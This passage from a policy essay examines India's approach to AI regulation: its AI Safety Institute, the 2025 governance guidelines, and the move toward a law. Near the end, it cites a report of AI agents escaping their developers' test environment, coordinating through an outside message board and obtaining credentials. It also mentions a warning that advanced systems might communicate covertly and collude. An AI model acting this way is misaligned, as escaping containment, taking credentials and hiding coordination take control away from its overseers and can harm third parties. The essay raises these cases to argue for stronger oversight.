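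The objection overstates how centralised the European system is. Duties under the Act depend heavily on how AI is used, although the committee describes it as binding all AI applications to one framework regardless of sector or use. For banks, the Act normally leaves enforcement to the authorities that already supervise them. A European lender with a faulty credit model would probably answer to its financial supervisor, much as an Indian one answers to the Reserve Bank. India could pass one law with a list of high-risk uses and let existing regulators enforce it. The real disagreement is whether Parliament should make that list binding or leave it to regulators and companies.

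Others would rather wait, because the technology is changing quickly and a detailed law could be out of date before companies had learned to follow it. The Indian government took this view in April 2023, when it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The committee's survey of 612 financial institutions in early 2025 also gives the argument some support. Only 127 of them, or 21%, were using or developing AI, and most relied on fairly simple models.

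But the same survey shows the drawbacks of waiting. Credit underwriting made up almost 14% of the 583 applications that institutions reported, so lenders were already using or building AI to help decide who gets a loan. Of the 127 institutions, only 18% kept audit logs and 14% carried out regular audits. About a third checked for bias, but only during development. In a separate, more detailed survey by the Reserve Bank, 85% of respondents said they wanted a regulatory framework, which suggests that uncertainty was a burden to them as well.

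It makes sense to delay technical standards, such as how to measure whether a model's explanation is accurate, because researchers may find better methods. The case for delaying record-keeping rules is weak, because if a lender keeps no log of why its model refused a trader a loan in 2026, a regulator that gains new powers in 2028 will not be able to reconstruct the decision.

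## India's AI Safety Institute, its voluntary guidelines and the move towards a law

Delaying technical standards makes sense only if somebody works on them in the meantime. In several countries, an AI Safety Institute does this work. It is a public body that tests AI systems, studies their risks and helps to set standards. India had none when Sahiba published her essay on the subject on 22 October 2024. Observers expected the government to create one within the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that pays for computing power, datasets and training in AI.

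### The institute Sahiba proposed

Sahiba starts with three foreign examples. The British institute began in April 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and she likes that it works as a startup inside government, with flexible staffing. The United States put its institute inside NIST, which brought more than 280 organisations into a consortium to develop evidence-based guidelines. Singapore gave the task to its existing Digital Trust Centre and emphasised transparency about AI-generated content. She advises India to keep its institute adaptable and to involve universities, companies, startups and civil society in setting standards.

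Sahiba recommends a hub-and-spoke structure for the institute, with a central hub that sets the agenda and spokes that represent groups such as government bodies, companies, researchers and civil society organisations. The institute would test systems, help to set standards, and advise policymakers and businesses on "socio-technical" risks, which depend on how people use a technology as well as on the technology itself. It would look for harms specific to India's languages and communities. It would need good funding and researchers who keep track of new dangers. She thinks it could also act as a bridge between developed and developing countries.

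Britain set up its taskforce to study "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Sahiba borrows the taskforce's working methods, but her main recommendation on the Indian institute's scope is an application-level safety framework. That was a reasonable choice for a country that mostly uses models built elsewhere. But she does not ask for the institute to have the power to inspect companies, or discuss what should happen if a developer refuses to let it test its system.

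### The institute the government created

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. The Press Information Bureau (2025) described the institute's approach as "techno-legal", meaning that it builds legal requirements into the technology. It listed eight projects, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur on machine unlearning, a way to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) said the institute would follow a hub-and-spoke model, with universities, research institutions and private companies as partners.

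This resembles what Sahiba had suggested three months earlier, though there is no evidence that officials took the design from her. She wanted the spokes to represent groups with different interests. Under IndiaAI's call for partners, each partner instead sets up a "cell" to carry out technical work the institute assigns, which makes the spokes closer to research contractors. A civil society group that thinks the institute is studying the wrong risks has no obvious way to object within this structure.

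By late July 2026 the Mission was supporting 13 projects on responsible AI, according to Nadkarni, in areas such as reducing bias, detecting deepfakes and assessing risk. These may produce useful tools, but developing tools is different from testing the products Indians already use. In October 2026 Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The Hindustan Times published an opinion piece that month titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), 20 months after the minister had announced one.

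The institute's position inside the IndiaAI Mission could also create a conflict of interest. Under the Mission's first phase of support for Indian models, four startups receive help with up to 25% of their computing costs, with 60% of that help in the form of equity. If the institute tests those models, it will be judging products in which its parent programme has a financial interest. Sahiba mentions the institute's expected place in the Mission without objecting to it.

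### From the January 2025 draft to the November guidelines

The government was meanwhile working on general guidelines. In 2023 it had set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, and a subcommittee of that group wrote the draft report that MeitY published in January 2025. The draft drew more than 2,500 responses. In July MeitY appointed a new committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. This committee produced the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, released on 5 November.

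AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) treats the final text as putting the January draft's principles into practice, while LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) calls it a "significantly changed revision". Both are partly right, because the committee kept the idea of governing by principles but adapted its seven principles from the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI report, which came out seven months after the draft.

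The committee's principles, which it calls "sutras", are trust, putting people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, systems that people can understand, and safety with resilience and sustainability. Most could appear in any country's framework, but innovation over restraint is distinctive. Under it, regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution, "all other things being equal". Read literally, this is only a tie-breaker, but the committee also tells regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary, and to prioritise harm that is "real and present". The advice on approvals and licences reverses the approach MeitY tried in March 2024.

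The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. Existing laws cover many harms. For example, the police can use the Information Technology Act and the criminal code against someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person. The committee also found gaps. India bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus, because some parents use them to abort girls, and the committee wants officials to check whether that law covers AI that reads medical scans. It also thought that safe harbour probably does not protect many systems that generate or alter content, and asked for an amendment to settle the question. This was still unresolved in mid-2026, when a junior minister told Parliament that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on the service and what it does.

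Otherwise the committee relies mainly on voluntary measures. It asks companies to publish reports on the risks of their systems, follow codes of practice and set up channels for complaints. In return, companies might get government recognition or access to a "sandbox", a controlled setting where they can test a product with some legal protection. Some voluntary measures could become compulsory as the industry matures. The committee is not entirely consistent, since it also recommends that the government "mandate" complaint channels and "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, both of which would need binding rules.

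It also proposed a national database of AI incidents, where companies, regulators and the public could report harm. Companies would not face penalties for reporting. The aim is to learn which harms occur in India and base risk levels on them. This is sensible, because risk levels copied from Europe might miss harms connected with caste or language. But the committee wants evidence of harm before it recommends stricter rules, and much of that evidence has to come from companies that may not want them. A lender may not know that it has wrongly refused loans, and has little reason to report it if it does. Compulsory reporting of serious incidents would make the database far more useful.

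In April 2026 the government created two planned bodies to coordinate all this. The AI Governance and Economic Group brings together ministries and regulators, and an expert committee advises it. Nadkarni reports that the MeitY secretary chairs the committee and that its members include academics and three industry associations. She names no civil society organisation among them.

### How the guidelines compare with Sahiba's proposals

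The committee and Sahiba agree most closely on what to regulate. The committee says India generally aims to govern applications of AI through sectoral regulators "and not to regulate the underlying technology itself", which is very similar to Sahiba's application-level framework. The committee also gives the Safety Institute an advisory role, wants it to take part in the international network of such institutes, and asks the government to fund it adequately.

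The guidelines are more explicit about risk than Sahiba's essay. A low-risk application might need only basic reporting and a complaints channel, while a high-risk one in health or finance might need further safeguards. The guidelines also cover liability, which the essay does not. They fall short of what she wanted on participation, because the institutions India has built give industry and academia a clearer role than civil society. Sahiba does not appear to have published a response to the guidelines.

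### The charge of self-regulation

Sinha (2025), in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, argued that the government was planning a framework that "focuses largely on industry self-regulation", and doubted whether the document should be called regulatory. The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* objected to the principle of innovation over restraint, which in its view puts fast deployment ahead of precaution and people's rights. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India’s New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, was more favourable and credited the committee with making trust and inclusion part of the framework.

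The government told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that the guidelines were risk-based. It said India could rely on existing laws and sectoral regulators and did not need a single law across sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). This argument is fair for lending, which the Reserve Bank supervises, but weak for recruitment, which has no comparable regulator.

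The government has also conceded part of Sinha's argument. Its 15 February 2026 summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* says that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that people often have no effective way to complain.

"Self-regulation" is an odd term for the state's many uses of AI. After an AI summit in February 2026, ministries submitted about 762 suggestions for where the government could use it. An industry code would do little for someone whom a welfare department's software turns away. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues for an Indian statute that borrows the EU's risk-based design and holds the state to the same standard as business. Holding the state to that standard matters more in India than a precise list of risk levels, because people can't switch governments the way they can sometimes switch banks.

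### From no law to a promised law

Some binding rules on AI already exist. Amended IT Rules have covered deepfakes and other AI-generated content since 20 February 2026. According to the government's February summary, they provide for complaints and set faster deadlines for removing harmful material. MeitY had tried to deal with synthetic media by letter in March 2024, and the amended rules give that effort a firmer legal basis. But they still work mainly through intermediaries, so they are better suited to removing a fake video from a platform than to changing the model that made it.

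The government's policy on a general AI law changed within a few months. At the end of April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the new Governance and Economic Group would press for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of large language models. On 11 June, Vaishnaw said in an interview that India needed a new law because AI had changed the world so much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. Nadkarni noted that this seemed to contradict the earlier policy, but that the government might just cover AI in a revised version of that Act.

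S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, made a similar argument in early July. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reports him saying that existing laws had been adequate for the first problems AI caused, but that the risks were changing. On 9 July, Krishnan announced that the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

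On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, mainly on safety and deepfakes. He also said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). That view doesn't rule out binding rules, but it suggests that a new law may keep much of the voluntary system. On 23 October he said that the risks now justified a law and that the paper would appear in the coming weeks.

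The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December 2026. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models when the paper was delayed, according to the headline of Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). India therefore has no published draft, and nobody outside government can say whether the law will cover developers, deployers or both.

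### Dangers that arise before anyone applies a model

The ministry's reason for the delay points to a weakness in the approach that Sahiba and the drafting committee share. If regulators deal only with applications, they may be unable to act on a general-purpose model that is dangerous before anyone has built a product with it. The six categories of risk in the guidelines can be used to test this. The first two columns below follow the guidelines, and the third is an assessment of how far rules for applications could help.

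| Risk | Example | What rules for applications can do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data | Make platforms remove fakes, but not stop someone running a model privately |
| Bias and discrimination | A hiring decision made with inaccurate data | Make the employer test the tool and review its decisions |
| Lack of transparency | Developing a system with personal data, without consent | Little, because the harm happens during development |
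| Systemic risk | Disruption from a concentrated market | Make each company plan for losing its supplier |
| Loss of control | An AI system that disrupts public safety | Require human approval and a way to switch the product off |
| National security | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Make the likely targets improve their defences |

Rules for applications are strongest against bias, because an employer or bank makes the harmful decision and a regulator can hold it responsible. They are weaker when no organisation has deployed the system that causes the harm. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes AI agents that escaped their developers' closed test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No hospital or bank was using these agents, so a sectoral regulator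 would have had no company to inspect, and the victim was not a customer.

The drafting committee had already warned that advanced systems might communicate covertly and work together in ways that lead to a loss of control. Its main remedies are audit trails, monitoring and human approval for important decisions, but it gives no Indian authority the power to check whether developers use them in their own laboratories.

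The same limit applies to cyberattacks. The Reserve Bank's June 2026 order on AI-driven cyber risks covered lenders' own weaknesses, but the Reserve Bank could not examine the models an attacker might use. In July India was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, a programme of the American developer Anthropic, to test the security of India's critical digital systems, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). If India had a right to test such models, it would have less need to negotiate for access.

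There is still a serious case for keeping rules on models voluntary. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He thinks a blanket law would burden startups and multinationals' technology centres in India, which employ about 2.36 million people. He would make rules binding for uses such as hiring and credit, but keep them voluntary for models until an Indian laboratory trains a frontier model or a deployed system causes widespread harm.

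His argument works against a law that puts the same duties on everyone who builds or uses a model. It is weaker against duties that apply only to the few companies building the most capable models, since an Indian startup using their products would have no duties under such a law. His two conditions also don't cover cyberattacks in which a model trained abroad harms Indians without any Indian company deploying it. And if regulators wait for widespread harm, many people will already have been hurt by the time they learn that a rule was necessary.

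Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the testing company AiEnsured, wants an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents and delay the release of high-risk and frontier models. His company would gain from compulsory testing, but he is right that a body without such powers can do little when a developer refuses to cooperate. The power to delay a release is the most doubtful part of his proposal. If India kept a foreign model off its market, attackers elsewhere could still use it against Indian targets, and Indian defenders would lose access to it.

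A narrower rule would avoid most of this difficulty. India could require developers that sell the most capable models there to give the Safety Institute their test results, report serious incidents and let it run its own tests in Indian languages. Large developers would probably accept this to keep their Indian customers. The rule would not cover models that are never sold in India or are still in a foreign laboratory, so India would also need agreements with the governments of the countries where those developers work. Sahiba's idea of the institute as an international bridge would help here, but foreign governments will have more reason to share information with an institute that can test frontier models than with one that only assigns research projects.
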